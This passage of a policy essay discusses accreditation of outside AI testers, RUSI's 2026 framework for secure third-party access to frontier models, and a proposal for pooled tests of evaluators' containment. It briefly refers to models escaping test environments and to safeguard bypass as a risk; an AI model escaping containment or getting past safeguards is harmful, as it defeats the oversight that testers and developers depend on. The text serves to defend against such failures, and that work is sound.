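Testers are also scarce. The field is so young that a rule requiring five years of experience in testing AI models would exclude almost everyone. The rule could count experience in conventional hacking, but a good penetration tester may know little about elicitation or misleading test results. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access. An accreditation body could start from a standard like this and add requirements for containment.

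The supervisor would also need the right skills. The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate in Britain, but another organisation should inspect its test environments because the institute has had a containment failure of its own.

### RUSI's framework for access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has studied the separate risk that outside testing could expose a developer's model and secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts from developers, testing organisations, governments and elsewhere. Google supported the project, but the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

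The paper identifies seven risks. An attacker might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. Sensitive material might leak by accident, someone might steal a tester's login details, or access might stay open after the test ends. As an example of an accidental leak, the paper cites Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave the model to approved researchers in 2023.

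Hurel and colleagues rate each risk for six types of access, from asking the model questions to working with its training data or computing infrastructure. They match the risks with protective measures and assign each measure to the developer, the tester or both. For example, a tester should get only the access its task requires, and for a limited time. They argue against blanket restrictions, because a developer that can control these risks has less reason to refuse deep access.

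This would make it safer for one firm to work for several competing developers. It would have done little about the failures of 2026, because the paper deals mainly with people who misuse access or make mistakes that others can exploit. It mentions models that misbehave on their own but leaves them outside its main scope. RUSI published the paper in May 2026, before Irregular's failures became public. Omer Nevo, a co-founder of Irregular, was among the participants.

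Google's support doesn't show that it influenced the conclusions, but the choice of subject suits a developer. Theft of a model would hurt Google directly, while a model that escapes from a test would mostly hurt other companies. A framework for secure testing needs to guard against both, but developers have less reason to pay for preventing escapes.

Article 26 of DORA could help with that. It sometimes lets several financial companies that depend on the same technology supplier share a single test of it, called a pooled test. AI developers that use the same tester could likewise jointly hire another security firm to attack the tester's evaluation environment from the inside, starting from the machine where the model normally runs and trying to reach the internet. If the firm succeeded, every client of the tester would hear about it on the same day, and none would run another model there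 until the firm had tried again and failed.
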